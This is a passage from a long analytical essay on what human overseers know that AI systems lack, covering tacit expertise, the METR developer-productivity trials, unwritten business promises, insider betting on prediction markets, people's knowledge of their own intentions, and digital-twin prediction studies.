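In all of these cases the skill left a record. Almost everything a support agent or an online tutor reads and writes is in the transcript, so a model can see what the expert responded to and how. Even so, Cho and colleagues could use only 122 of their 280 test conversations, because the others did not contain enough information to work out the original problem. The engineer at the gate leaves a much less complete record. A log might show that she stopped the motor at 6.40, but unless somebody also recorded the sound, a model could not learn what she had heard.

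### Asking for what nobody wrote down

An AI can ask for unrecorded facts instead of inferring them, if somebody is willing to supply them. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025) built an AI interviewer to find out what a company's undocumented data tables mean. It starts by questioning a randomly chosen junior employee. After each answer, it updates its description of the table, criticises the result and decides whether to continue or try somebody else. If an employee names a colleague who may know more, it goes to that colleague next.

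Zuin and colleagues tested the interviewer in 864 simulated runs. In each simulated company, one employee knew everything about a table, and pieces of that knowledge had spread to others the way an infection does. The interviewer's final description mentioned every column of the table in 820 runs, or 94.9 percent. In companies with 200 employees, it reached the one fully informed person in only 14 percent of runs, so it must often have assembled the answer from people who each knew a part. Hayek thought no central authority could gather this kind of scattered knowledge.

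The test was lenient. The interviewer began with the table's name and columns, so mentioning every column was a low bar. On a scale from 1 to 5, its descriptions averaged 4.4 for faithfulness to the original but only 2.7 for coherence. More importantly, the employees were language models that had received their knowledge as written text and had no careers to protect. Despite the word "tacit" in the title, the experiment tested whether an AI can find facts that people can state, not whether it can learn skills they cannot describe.

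Cullen and colleagues surveyed 1,039 American workers, and over 80 percent said they had know-how about dealing with clients and managing projects that went beyond their firm's documents. Half of the participants also watched a video explaining that records of people's work can train AI, while the rest watched a similar video without that information. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* summarises a later version of the study, with 971 participants. Of those told that work records can train AI, 41 percent turned down a $10 bonus for sharing their past survey answers, compared with 25 percent of the others.

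Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a similar reluctance in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, a study of 61 professionals who completed simulated tasks from their own line of work. An AI system then summarised the expertise they had shown, and they decided whether their organisation could reuse it. They were less likely to agree to reuse by an AI than by another professional. Those who agreed to AI reuse shared their conversations less often than their finished work or written reasoning, partly because the conversations contained sensitive information that an AI might misread. In one task, for example, an employee complained privately about a manager and asked for the complaint not to be filed.

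Overseers may have the same reason to hold back, since an engineer whose job depends on knowing things the AI does not gains little by telling it everything. Giving people credit for sharing might change that. Cullen's *Creating AI Coworkers* is a registered trial at a large consulting firm, due to run until July 2027. Employees in the trial train AI agents on their own knowledge, and half of them earn recognition and promotion opportunities for doing so.

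### When the knowledge was missing

Software development can show what happens when an AI works alongside people who know a great deal that it does not. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for five years on average. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When allowed AI, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude models from that period.

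Tasks took the developers 19 percent longer when they could use AI. They had predicted that it would cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20 percent.

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it when it didn't help. They knew their projects very well. The projects were large and complicated. The AI was unreliable, and the developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions. They also relied on undocumented knowledge of the code that the AI lacked, which Becker and colleagues call implicit repository context.

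The evidence for this last cause comes from developers' reports. One said that he and his colleagues knew what data the code would have to handle, while the model did not. It could not tell that a particular line had to stay because of an odd backward-compatibility case, and he found it very hard to give the model this sort of context. Another said that the AI behaved like a new contributor and made edits in the wrong places.

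The paper calls such knowledge tacit, but this developer was able to explain that the line had to stay for the sake of older versions, and a comment beside it would have given the AI that fact. The difficulty was probably the number of such facts. After five years on a project, a developer may know thousands of them and cannot tell in advance which ones the AI will need. Nor did the human always know more about the project. One developer reported that Cursor found a testing function in his own project that he had not known existed.

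AI also slowed developers more on tasks they considered themselves expert in. This could be because the AI lacked their private knowledge, or because experts were already quick at familiar work and had little to gain from help. The 19 percent therefore cannot measure what private knowledge was worth.

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The table shows how task time changed when AI was allowed, so a minus sign means developers were faster. The confidence interval is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

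| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero. More fundamentally, METR considers the new data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed said they withheld some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours alone and 2 hours with AI. The experiment was missing many of the people and tasks that AI probably helped most. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may have made this worse. Some developers also ran AI agents on one task while working on another, which made it hard to tell how long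 each task took.

METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that its estimates likely understate the benefit. But it calls the data only very weak evidence of the size of the change. The experiment also could not show why developers became faster. The newer tools may have recovered more of a project's unwritten history, or they may have written better code and searched the files more thoroughly. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to count how often a developer corrected the AI by supplying a fact that was nowhere in the repository.

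## Can an AI find out what people have promised and what they plan?

A promise may exist only in the memories of the two people involved, and a plan only in the mind of the person who has it. An AI has to learn of them from those people or infer them from what they do, whereas anyone can check a fact about a gate or a line of code by looking in the right place.

### Promises nobody writes down

Even businesses, with lawyers and money at stake, do not always put their promises in writing. *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (Macaulay, 1963) reported interviews with 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms. Many preferred to rely on a handshake, a short letter or a man's word, even when the risks were serious. One packaging manufacturer printed each customer's design on its goods, so it could not resell them if the customer backed out. Yet when it checked a sample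 of its orders from 1953 to 1956, it found that it had failed to agree terms with the customer, or to form a binding contract at all, in about 60 to 75 percent of them, depending on the year.

Even when a contract existed, it could be a poor guide to what the parties expected of each other. A buyer who cancels a binding order may owe the seller its lost profit. But all ten purchasing agents Macaulay asked expected to be able to cancel and pay only for the seller's major expenses, such as scrapped steel, and all 17 salespeople he asked said they often had to accept cancellations. An AI that had read only the contracts might propose billing a customer for lost profit, but a sales manager would know that this would end the relationship.

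Macaulay's businessmen left so much unwritten because detailed contracts take time to negotiate and insisting on one can suggest distrust. If something went wrong, they telephoned each other and worked it out, because they wanted to do business again. Similar reasons apply outside business. A hospital manager may know that the head nurse expects to hear about a new shift pattern before her staff do, but a written rule about it would look petty. People seldom list the favours they are owed, because listing favours makes them start to look like debts.

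People now use email or text messages to settle much of what they settled by telephone in 1963, so an AI that can read these messages would find many promises of the kind that Macaulay's businessmen left no trace of. But it might not recognise them as promises. One lawyer told Macaulay that businessmen often felt they had an order, not a contract, and spoke of cancelling the order instead of breaching the contract. If an AI asked such a person to list his contractual commitments, he could give an honest answer that left out most of what he had agreed to.

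Economists call understandings of this sort relational contracts. Gibbons and Henderson (2011), in *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities*, define them as informal agreements that people keep because of what they expect from each other in future. They argue that a relational contract has to solve the problems of credibility, whether the other side will believe the promise, and clarity, whether both sides understand it in the same way. Credibility might in principle come instantly, but clarity may take time to develop.

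The clarity problem limits what an AI can learn from a written promise. Suppose it finds a message in which a reservoir engineer promises a village that someone will call "before any large release". The message does not define "large". The engineer and the villagers may have worked that out over ten winters, through complaints and an angry visit. They may also have agreed that a call after midnight should go to the baker, who is awake. Even after reading the message, the AI knows much less than the engineer about what would break the promise.

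### Why behaviour reveals a promise poorly

An AI could try to infer promises from what people do, but someone keeping a promise often behaves exactly like someone looking after her own interests.

The standard economic model of a relational contract shows how wide the overlap can be. Suppose that breaking a promise would end a relationship worth v per month, and that the person discounts the future at a rate of r per month. A purely self-interested person will keep the promise as long as keeping it costs no more than the relationship is worth:

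cost of keeping the promise ≤ v/r

If a customer is worth 1,000 a month to a supplier and the monthly discount rate is 1 percent, the relationship is worth 100,000. A supplier who cares only about money will keep any promise that costs less than that, and so will a supplier who would never break his word. Years of records might contain no case where the two would have acted differently.

The same problem arises if the AI does not know whether there is a promise. Suppose the telephone log shows that the engineer called the village before each of the last twelve releases. She may have promised to, or she may have called because a villager used to read a river gauge for her. She would have made all twelve calls in either case, so an AI that first thought the two explanations equally likely should still think so after the twelfth call.

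Now suppose the water authority installs an automatic gauge, so that calling the village is only a nuisance to her. If she would still call 95 percent of the time because of a promise, but only 10 percent of the time without one, then one more call raises the probability of a promise from 50 to about 90 percent. The AI can therefore learn more from a few occasions when calling is a nuisance than from years of occasions when it is easy. But if the AI waits for such an occasion, the first one may be the evening when it proposes a release without a call.

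An AI can often predict what people will do without knowing what they have promised, because people tend to keep their habits. It is more likely to go wrong when it proposes changing a habit. For example, an AI in charge of purchasing might notice that its company pays one supplier 3 percent more than a rival charges. The company may be paying for better quality, or may never have checked the price. Or the supplier may have kept its factory open over a holiday two years ago to rescue an order, and the head of purchasing may have told the supplier's owner that she would not forget it. The invoices would look the same in each case, but switching suppliers would be sensible if nobody had checked the price and a betrayal if the head of purchasing had given her word.

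### Plans that public data cannot reveal

Other people's plans matter to an overseer because an action that makes sense today may be a mistake once someone else has acted. If a company is about to close an office, its AI should not renew the lease, however well it forecasts rents. But if the plan is secret, the AI may have no way to know that this office is different from the others.

A forecaster who works only from public data can lack a decisive fact, just as the actuarial table had no entry for a broken leg. Suppose that threats and troop movements of a certain kind are followed by a raid within a month in 7 cases out of 100. Then 7 percent is the right forecast in all 100 cases, even though in some the planners have already chosen a date. A more skilled forecaster can do better only if the public signs differ between cases, and people who plan a secret operation try to prevent such differences.

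Prediction markets allow a rough test of this. On Polymarket, the site in most of the cases below, people buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 7 cents implies a probability of about 7 percent. The price combines the judgement of many traders, some of whom now use AI forecasting bots. If somebody with inside knowledge bets against that price, we can compare their judgement with the market's.

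American special forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro before dawn on 3 January 2026. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit*, an army soldier, Gannon Ken Van Dyke, had helped plan the operation from about 8 December. Prosecutors allege that he opened a Polymarket account on 26 December and placed the first of about 13 bets the next day. He allegedly staked about $33,034 in total and made a profit of about $409,881. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ and CFTC Charge Army Soldier for Prediction Markets Insider Trading* (2026), a law firm's summary of the court papers, adds that he bought more than 436,000 shares in a contract on Maduro being out of office by 31 January, at an average price of about 7.4 cents.

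The courts have not yet decided the case. Fisher's *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet* (2026) reported that in October the judge was considering whether the bet was insider trading. ABC News' *Soldier who placed Polymarket bets on Maduro raid* (2026) reported on 1 December that Van Dyke had pleaded not guilty, that his lawyer disputed that New York was the right place to try him, and that the trial was due to begin on 7 December.

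If the allegations are true, Van Dyke did not need to be a good forecaster to beat the market. But his knowledge had limits, because he also bet that President Trump would invoke war powers against Venezuela, which would have taken a separate decision by the president. According to WOND's *Tentative trial date set for soldier who allegedly made $400,000* (2026), a defence lawyer argued at a June hearing that prosecutors would have to prove who was in the Situation Room and who decided on the capture. Someone who helps plan a raid knows it may happen, but the president can still call it off.

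Similar bets preceded the American and Israeli strike on Iran on 28 February 2026. *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir, 2026) reports that six new Polymarket accounts together made about $1.2 million, buying at prices as low as 10 cents. One account made about $553,000. It first bet 71 minutes before the news broke, when the market price implied a 17 percent chance of a strike. The accounts are pseudonymous, so we can't rule out that these traders were lucky.

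An Israeli indictment accuses a reserve major of telling a friend about the June 2025 attack on Iran two days before it began, according to Ynetnews' *An Air Force major knew about the date of the attack*. The friend allegedly won $162,000 and shared it with him. Michigan Public (2026) reported that prosecutors charged a reservist and a civilian with bribery and obstruction of justice.

Individual cases could be a misleading selection, because losing bets rarely make the news. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) examined all 435,672 markets that Polymarket had settled by mid-March 2026. It defined a longshot as a bet of at least $2,500 at a price of 35 cents or less. Longshots won 14 percent of the time overall and 25 percent in political markets, but 52 percent in markets on the military and defence. If the prices had been accurate,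 no group of these bets should have won much more than 35 percent of the time.

Longshot bets can also do well without inside knowledge. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective notes that they did so on Donald Trump's election in 2024, when the market had underestimated his chances. Mitts and Ofir looked for informed trading differently, by scoring each trader's position in each market on its size, timing, profitability and concentration on one outcome. The positions they flagged won 69.9 percent of the time and made about $143 million more than expected. Selecting partly for profitability raises the win rate, but they report that in a statistical test it far exceeded what chance would produce. They accept that some of the patterns could be coincidence.

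The Anti-Corruption Data Collective also considers which plans are most likely to leak. Nobody knows an election result in advance, because millions of people decide it, and few people know what one politician will say tomorrow. The risk is greatest for institutional decisions, such as a military strike or a change in interest rates, because many people have to prepare them. An overseer is also most likely to know something useful about decisions of this kind. She may well have heard about her own organisation's plans, and perhaps those of the organisations it works with, months before they become public.

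### AI against expert forecasters

The best AI systems now forecast about as accurately as the best humans, so these cases tell us more about AI than they would if it were still poor at forecasting. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The leading system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms, which no system had done before. These questions often concern one-off events, where historical data help less.

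The comparison is indirect. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and ForecastBench has to adjust statistically for the difficulty of the different questions that AI systems have answered since. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects to this, and also to the fact that the superforecasters had little time and did not work in teams. (Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result.)

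Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a more direct contest in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots answer the same questions. The table gives the bots' average score against the professionals, where zero would be a tie (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
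| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead last summer was far too small to distinguish from chance. They did better as individuals, and four of the ten ranked above every bot.

Both contests compare forecasters who are outside the events they predict, not insiders like Van Dyke. An AI could therefore win every season and still know less about next week's raid than a sergeant preparing for it. But AI systems can pick up some inside knowledge from market prices. Good Judgment cites a finding by ForecastBench's team that GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, mostly copied the market price when the question included it. If insiders have already moved the price, a system that copies it benefits from what they know.

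### How an AI could learn of promises and plans

The simplest remedy is to let the AI read and hear more. Many companies already use AI note-takers, which join a video call, transcribe it and list what each person agreed to do. If the engineer had made her promise on such a call, it would have been in the minutes within an hour, with the date and her exact words. With access to mail and calendars, an AI can also learn of plans that nobody thought to tell it, such as a booking for a pump at the riverbed on Thursday. If the AI was uninformed because the company is informal rather than secretive, this access may remove much of the overseer's advantage.

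An AI can also infer people's plans from their preparations. In April 2019, analysts who tracked corporate jets using public flight data noticed that an Occidental Petroleum jet had flown to Omaha, where Warren Buffett's company Berkshire Hathaway is based. Within days, Berkshire announced that it would put $10 billion into Occidental's bid for a rival. An AI could look for similar clues across many thousands of aircraft, job advertisements and purchase orders, which is more than any team of analysts could watch.

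An AI can also find clues to people's plans in insiders' bets. Polymarket publishes every trade under a pseudonym, and according to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, some AI bots look for patterns that suggest insider trading so that their users can make the same bets. At a win rate of 52 percent, a bot that staked equal sums on every military longshot in the Collective's data, at the original prices, would have made a profit of at least 49 percent. In practice, a bot copying these bets would have made less, because the price has usually moved by the time the original bet is visible.

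Such clues often come late. According to prosecutors, Van Dyke had known of the operation for about 19 days when he made his first bet, a week before Maduro's capture. The Iran account's bet would have given an AI only 71 minutes' warning before the news. Few people will ever bet on whether a crew works in a riverbed, and a plan that nobody bets on may leave no clue of this kind.

### What stays off the record

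The law restricts which conversations an AI may record. American federal law generally lets one participant in a conversation record it without telling the others, but California and about a dozen other states require everyone's consent, at least for confidential conversations. In Germany it is a crime to record someone's private speech without authority. These laws apply to AI note-takers too. A class action filed in California in August 2025 accuses the company Otter.ai of recording people on calls without their consent. So the engineer's employer may be able to approve a note-taker for its staff, but not for the villagers or the neighbouring crew.

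People who know a secret may also have a duty to keep it. According to the Justice Department, Van Dyke had signed an agreement never to reveal classified information "by writing, words, conduct, or otherwise". Mitts and Ofir note that government employees and corporate insiders owe duties of confidentiality, and argue that American regulators should treat betting on confidential information as a breach. An executive who knows of a coming merger may not be free to mention it to the AI that handles her company's leases, particularly if another company runs the AI or if colleagues outside the deal can question it. Some organisations will deliberately withhold such information from an AI, just as banks keep their traders from learning what their merger advisers are working on.

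Stricter enforcement could also remove some of the clues. If prosecutions deter soldiers from betting, military secrets will be safer, but prices will reveal less about what armies are about to do. Insiders who still bet can keep their bets small to avoid notice. The screen that Mitts and Ofir used ignores positions below $500 and cannot catch these traders.

People change what they say when they expect somebody to read it later. The committee that sets American interest rates had taped its meetings for years, but until 1993 many members did not know that the transcripts had been kept. That year the Federal Reserve agreed to publish them after a delay, and the political scientist David Stasavage and the economist Ellen Meade found that members voiced less disagreement afterwards. Office workers seem likely to react similarly to a note-taker. Song and colleagues lend this some support, having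 found that professionals were reluctant to let an AI reuse their conversations. A manager who wants to promise someone a promotion can wait until the call ends and do it in the corridor.

More recording will therefore capture some kinds of statements more fully than others. Routine commitments will probably go on record, because nobody minds. Sensitive ones, which are often those that would change a decision, will move to unrecorded conversations. An AI with complete minutes of every meeting could then become too confident that it knows what people have agreed, and stop asking too early.

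### What the overseer does not know

An overseer also misses most of what other people promise and plan. Van Dyke allegedly knew about one operation in one country, and millions of other Americans knew no more about it than the market reflected. The engineer heard about the crew only because she happened to have lunch with its foreman. Otherwise, she would have approved the release knowing as little about the danger as the AI did.

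People can also deceive the engineer. The former congressman George Santos traded a contract connected with the State of the Union address, and Akin's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading* reports that the regulator found he had misled the public about his travel plans in order to move the price in his favour. A contractor who wants the reservoir kept full could falsely tell the engineer that his men will be in the riverbed all week. Because she has known him for years, she may be better than the AI at judging whether he is honest, but knowing him could just as easily make her too trusting.

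Plans also change after people talk about them. The foreman may have moved his crew to the road at three o'clock without thinking to tell her. The district's rota would then be correct and her knowledge out of date.

Promises last longer than plans, but people forget them. An engineer who made a promise eight winters ago may remember it only when a villager complains, and if she retires, her successor may never hear of it. An AI that learned of the promise once could bring it up before every release of water from the dam. The village and the engineer would have good reason to want the AI to know, even though she would then have one fewer thing that only she can contribute.

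## Do people know their own intentions better than a model does?

The reservoir engineer's plan to drain the reservoir next month may look like the safest of her advantages, since nobody else can look inside her head. But knowing one's own mind can mean knowing what one now intends, what one will in fact do, or why. The engineer may be right that she intends to drain the reservoir on the 12th, wrong that she will do it on the 12th, and wrong again about what made her pick that date. An AI with years of her records might predict the date better than she can. (Her preferences are a separate matter, because she may wish she could keep the water and still intend to drain it.)

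### Knowing by deciding

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves. For example, someone who says "I am going to take a walk" is usually expressing an intention and needs no evidence about herself to say it, whereas someone who says "I am going to be sick" is usually making a prediction from how she feels.

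Anscombe imagined a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The list and the detective's record may contain the same words. But if the man buys margarine when butter is on his list, he has bought the wrong thing, and he cannot correct that by changing the list. If the detective writes "butter" when the man bought margarine, the record is wrong.

An intention is what a person means to do, while an AI's prediction is about what she will do. If an engineer intends to drain a reservoir on the 12th but does so on the 20th, an AI that predicted the 20th was right about the act. That does not show that she was wrong about what she intended.

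Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) explains that this kind of knowledge comes from deciding what to do. If a colleague asks the engineer whether she intends to drain the reservoir, she answers by considering the inlet, the weather and the water supply and making a decision, rather than by searching her mind for signs of an intention. Her answer has authority because it settles what she intends, which anyone else has to infer from evidence.

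Moran discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop and now finds himself near a gaming table. If the gambler treats his resolution as a fact about himself, it is weak evidence that he will abstain, because he remembers how earlier resolutions ended. To renew it, he has to think again about why he should not gamble, since predicting what he will do cannot replace deciding what to do.

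Not every philosopher accepts that people have this authority. Peter Carruthers argued in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011) that we learn of our own decisions by interpreting our inner speech, feelings and behaviour, much as we interpret other people. Some familiar cases fit his view. A woman may say for years that she intends to write to her brother, never start a letter, and finally admit that she never meant to. A friend, or a model with access to her calendar, might have inferred this before she did. But she had stopped thinking about that intention long ago. It is harder to see how she could be wrong about an intention she forms while answering a question about what she intends.

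### When the chooser hears the prediction

Telling a person what she will choose may change her choice. Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, argued from this in *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960). He supposed that the brain works as mechanically as a clock and an observer can calculate what a person will choose. The calculation may be perfectly correct if the observer keeps it secret, but showing it to her before she chooses changes the brain state he calculated from, because she now knows the prediction.

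The observer could try to allow for this by calculating what she would do if she believed him. MacKay replied that this new prediction is guaranteed to be correct only if she does believe it. If she doesn't, she may choose differently, and she would have been right to disbelieve it. So even a perfect observer has no prediction that she would be bound to accept before making up her mind.

Whether a prediction can come true after the engineer hears it depends on how she reacts. Suppose she must choose between the 12th and the 20th, and she dislikes being predictable so much that she always picks the date the AI did not name. Then any date the AI announces will be wrong, although a prediction it kept from her could still be right.

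Announcing a probability can get round the problem. In 1954 the economist Herbert Simon showed that a pollster could in principle publish a correct election forecast even if voters react to it. Suppose the AI tells the engineer that the probability of the 12th is p, and she then picks the 12th with probability 0.8 − 0.5p. The AI needs a figure that is still right after she has heard it:

p = 0.8 − 0.5p

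The solution is about 0.53. If the AI announces 53 percent, the probability is 53 percent, even though she reacts against the forecast.

David Velleman's *Epistemic Freedom* (1989) looks at the same situation from the chooser's side. Evidence normally limits what a person may reasonably say about the future, so someone with strong evidence of rain should not announce a dry day. But when the engineer says which day she will drain the reservoir, her statement can help make itself true. She would act on whichever date she named, so she could name either without being mistaken. Velleman called this epistemic freedom. An outsider may still have excellent evidence that she will name the 12th, but she does not have to follow that evidence in deciding. Velleman did not conclude from this that choices are unpredictable.

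An experiment by the psychologist Steven Sherman, published in 1980, suggests that people's predictions about themselves can affect what they do. When callers asked residents of Bloomington, Indiana, to spend three hours collecting for the American Cancer Society, 4 percent agreed. Callers first asked another group only to predict whether they would agree to such a request, and 48 percent said they would. When this group later received the real request, 31 percent agreed. The predictions were too optimistic, but making them apparently raised the rate of volunteering more than sevenfold. An AI may therefore change an overseer's plans by asking about them.

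Still, people have the freedom Velleman describes only to the extent that they control what they will do. The gambler, for example, can sincerely announce that he has stopped gambling and return to the table within an hour.

### From intention to act

In 2002 the psychologist Paschal Sheeran combined earlier meta-analyses covering 422 studies and found an average correlation of 0.53 between people's intentions and their behaviour. Squaring this gives 0.28, so differences in intention accounted for 28 percent of the variation in what people did.

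Even that may exaggerate how much intentions affect behaviour, because people who intend to do something often already have the habit or the opportunity. Thomas Webb and Sheeran (2006) therefore analysed 47 experiments that had succeeded in changing people's intentions. On average, intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by only 0.36.

Ryan Rhodes and Gert-Jan de Bruijn (2013) compared people's intentions to exercise with what they did, using ten studies with almost 4,000 participants. They found that 42 percent of participants intended to exercise and did, 36 percent intended to but did not, 21 percent neither intended to nor did, and 2 percent exercised without having intended to. So 46 percent of those who intended to exercise failed to, but only about 9 percent of those who did not intend to exercise did so.

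A "no" from one of these people was therefore more informative than a "yes". Someone who knew only that 44 percent of the group would exercise should raise that estimate to 54 percent for a person who intended to exercise, and lower it to 9 percent for a person who did not intend to. Intentions to exercise are hard to carry out because people have to keep up their resolve for weeks. The engineer only has to make one decision and book a contractor, who will come regardless of her mood, so her intentions at work may be more reliable.

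People also allow too little for this gap when they predict their own behaviour. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, asked students at Cornell University about a coming sale of daffodils for charity. Eighty-three percent predicted that they would buy at least one flower, but on average the students expected only 56 percent of their peers to do so. After the sale, 43 percent said they had bought one. In another experiment, students predicted that they would donate $2.44 of a $5 payment and that others would donate $1.83. Students who actually received the money gave $1.53.

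An article in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, concludes that people generally forecast their peers' behaviour more accurately than their own. *On the psychology of self-prediction* offers an explanation. When people imagine a future action, they picture it in an idealised and simplified form, and their current goals may influence them too much. They think too little about how else events could go and how similar plans worked out before. An AI reading the maintenance log would easily notice that the engineer's last six repairs all started late.

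But these results are group averages. A student who expects 56 percent of her classmates to buy daffodils has not predicted which ones will. In a 2006 paper, *The Mixed Blessings of Self-Knowledge in Behavioral Prediction*, the same two psychologists compared people's predictions of their own behaviour with predictions by peers. The self-predictions were too flattering overall, but they correlated better than the peers' predictions with what each person did. The engineer may always be too optimistic about her dates and still know which of her plans are serious. An AI could correct for her optimism, but she would have to tell it her plans first.

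### The reasons people give

People are less reliable when they explain their choices. In a test described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when giving reasons, and when an interviewer suggested that it had mattered, virtually everybody denied it.

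In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Students who had seen that pair were more likely to answer "Tide". Across eight such cues, memorising the related words doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10 to 20 percent. But the students almost never gave the words as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

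Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by applying general theories about what usually causes such choices, instead of observing the causes in themselves. In support, they noted that people who had only read about the experiments guessed much the same causes as the participants reported. If participants had special access to the causes, their accounts should have been better than an outsider's guess.

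The evidence has limits, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position because they did not want to look foolish, and no shopper was wrong about which pair she had chosen. The experiments also do not rule out that people could sometimes report such causes accurately, for example if interrupted while deciding. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the causes of a decision differ from the process of deciding, so a shopper who does not know the causes can still report the process reliably.

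The same caution applies when people say that an AI has not influenced them. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports experiments in which an AI system predicted whether participants would take one box or two. One participant who took both said "my mind was made up even before talking to the AI". There is little reason to doubt what this participant chose, but the stockings experiment gives us much more reason to doubt the claim that the prediction made no difference.

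An AI that works with an overseer should therefore be less certain of her explanations than of her decisions. If the engineer refuses a release and says the motor sounds wrong, the AI can be sure that she refused, but the real cause may be that this was its third request of the evening. An AI that learned only from her explanation could start listening for a sound that had nothing to do with her refusal.

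### What an accuracy score means

Digital twins provide the most direct evidence of how well a model can predict one person. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,058 Americans, who each spent about two and a half hours answering more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and opinions. The researchers gave a language model most of a person's answers and asked it to predict the rest. These digital twins were 71.7 percent accurate. When the participants answered the same questions again some weeks later, their new answers matched their earlier ones with 81.7 percent accuracy, so the twins were about 88 percent as accurate as the participants themselves.

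For example, suppose a woman answers ten yes-or-no questions and gives the same answer to eight of them two weeks later. A twin that matches seven of her original answers is 70 percent accurate. Its accuracy relative to her self-consistency is 87.5 percent (70 divided by 80), but it still got three of the ten answers wrong.

Dividing by self-consistency also makes poor predictions look better. In the Twin-2K-500 tests, random guessing was 59.2 percent accurate, partly because numerical answers earn credit for being close. Dividing that by the participants' self-consistency gives 72 percent. The twins' accuracy was only a little over halfway between random guessing and the participants' self-consistency.

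Self-consistency is not an upper limit on a twin's accuracy either. Suppose the woman has a 90 percent chance of saying yes each time she is asked a certain question, independently of her earlier answers. Two of her answers will agree 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A twin that always says yes will match her 90 percent of the time, or 110 percent of her self-consistency, even though it cannot predict when she will say no.

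More importantly for oversight, the participants in these tests answered the questions twice but did not predict their own later answers. The benchmark therefore measures how stable people's answers are, not how well people know themselves.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built AI simulations of 1,052 Americans from surveys and two-hour interviews conducted by an AI. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) report in *Synthetic Personalities* that, in an earlier version of the paper, the simulations predicted participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, 86 percent as accurately as participants repeated their own answers. If people repeat about 80 percent of their answers, the simulations predicted about 69 percent correctly. In the current version, which uses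 a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, the simulations predicted 72.8 percent correctly. Participants repeated 79.5 percent of their answers, so the simulations were about 92 percent as accurate as the participants themselves. Always guessing the most common answer was 59.3 percent accurate.

### Predicting this person, not the average one

A twin can be accurate on average just because people are alike, without capturing what is particular about anyone. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested this by inviting the Twin-2K-500 participants to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. They compared full twins with versions of the same model, GPT-4.1, that were given less information. In the table, an accuracy of 1 is a perfect match, and the correlation measures how well the predictions track who answers higher or lower than others.

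| Information used | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Giving a model hundreds of a person's answers about her character and choices improved its accuracy by only 0.002 compared with giving it her age, income, politics and similar facts, and the difference was not statistically significant. The answers improved the correlation more, but it remained low.

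Predictions can get better at ranking people without getting closer to their actual answers, as an example from Peng and colleagues shows. Two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that has only their demographics predicts 3 for both. Full twins might predict 3 and 5. Each prediction is still off by one point, but the twins' predictions put the two people in the right order.

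The twins' answers also varied less than the humans' on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, they were closer to the answers the model gave with no personal information than to the person's own answers.

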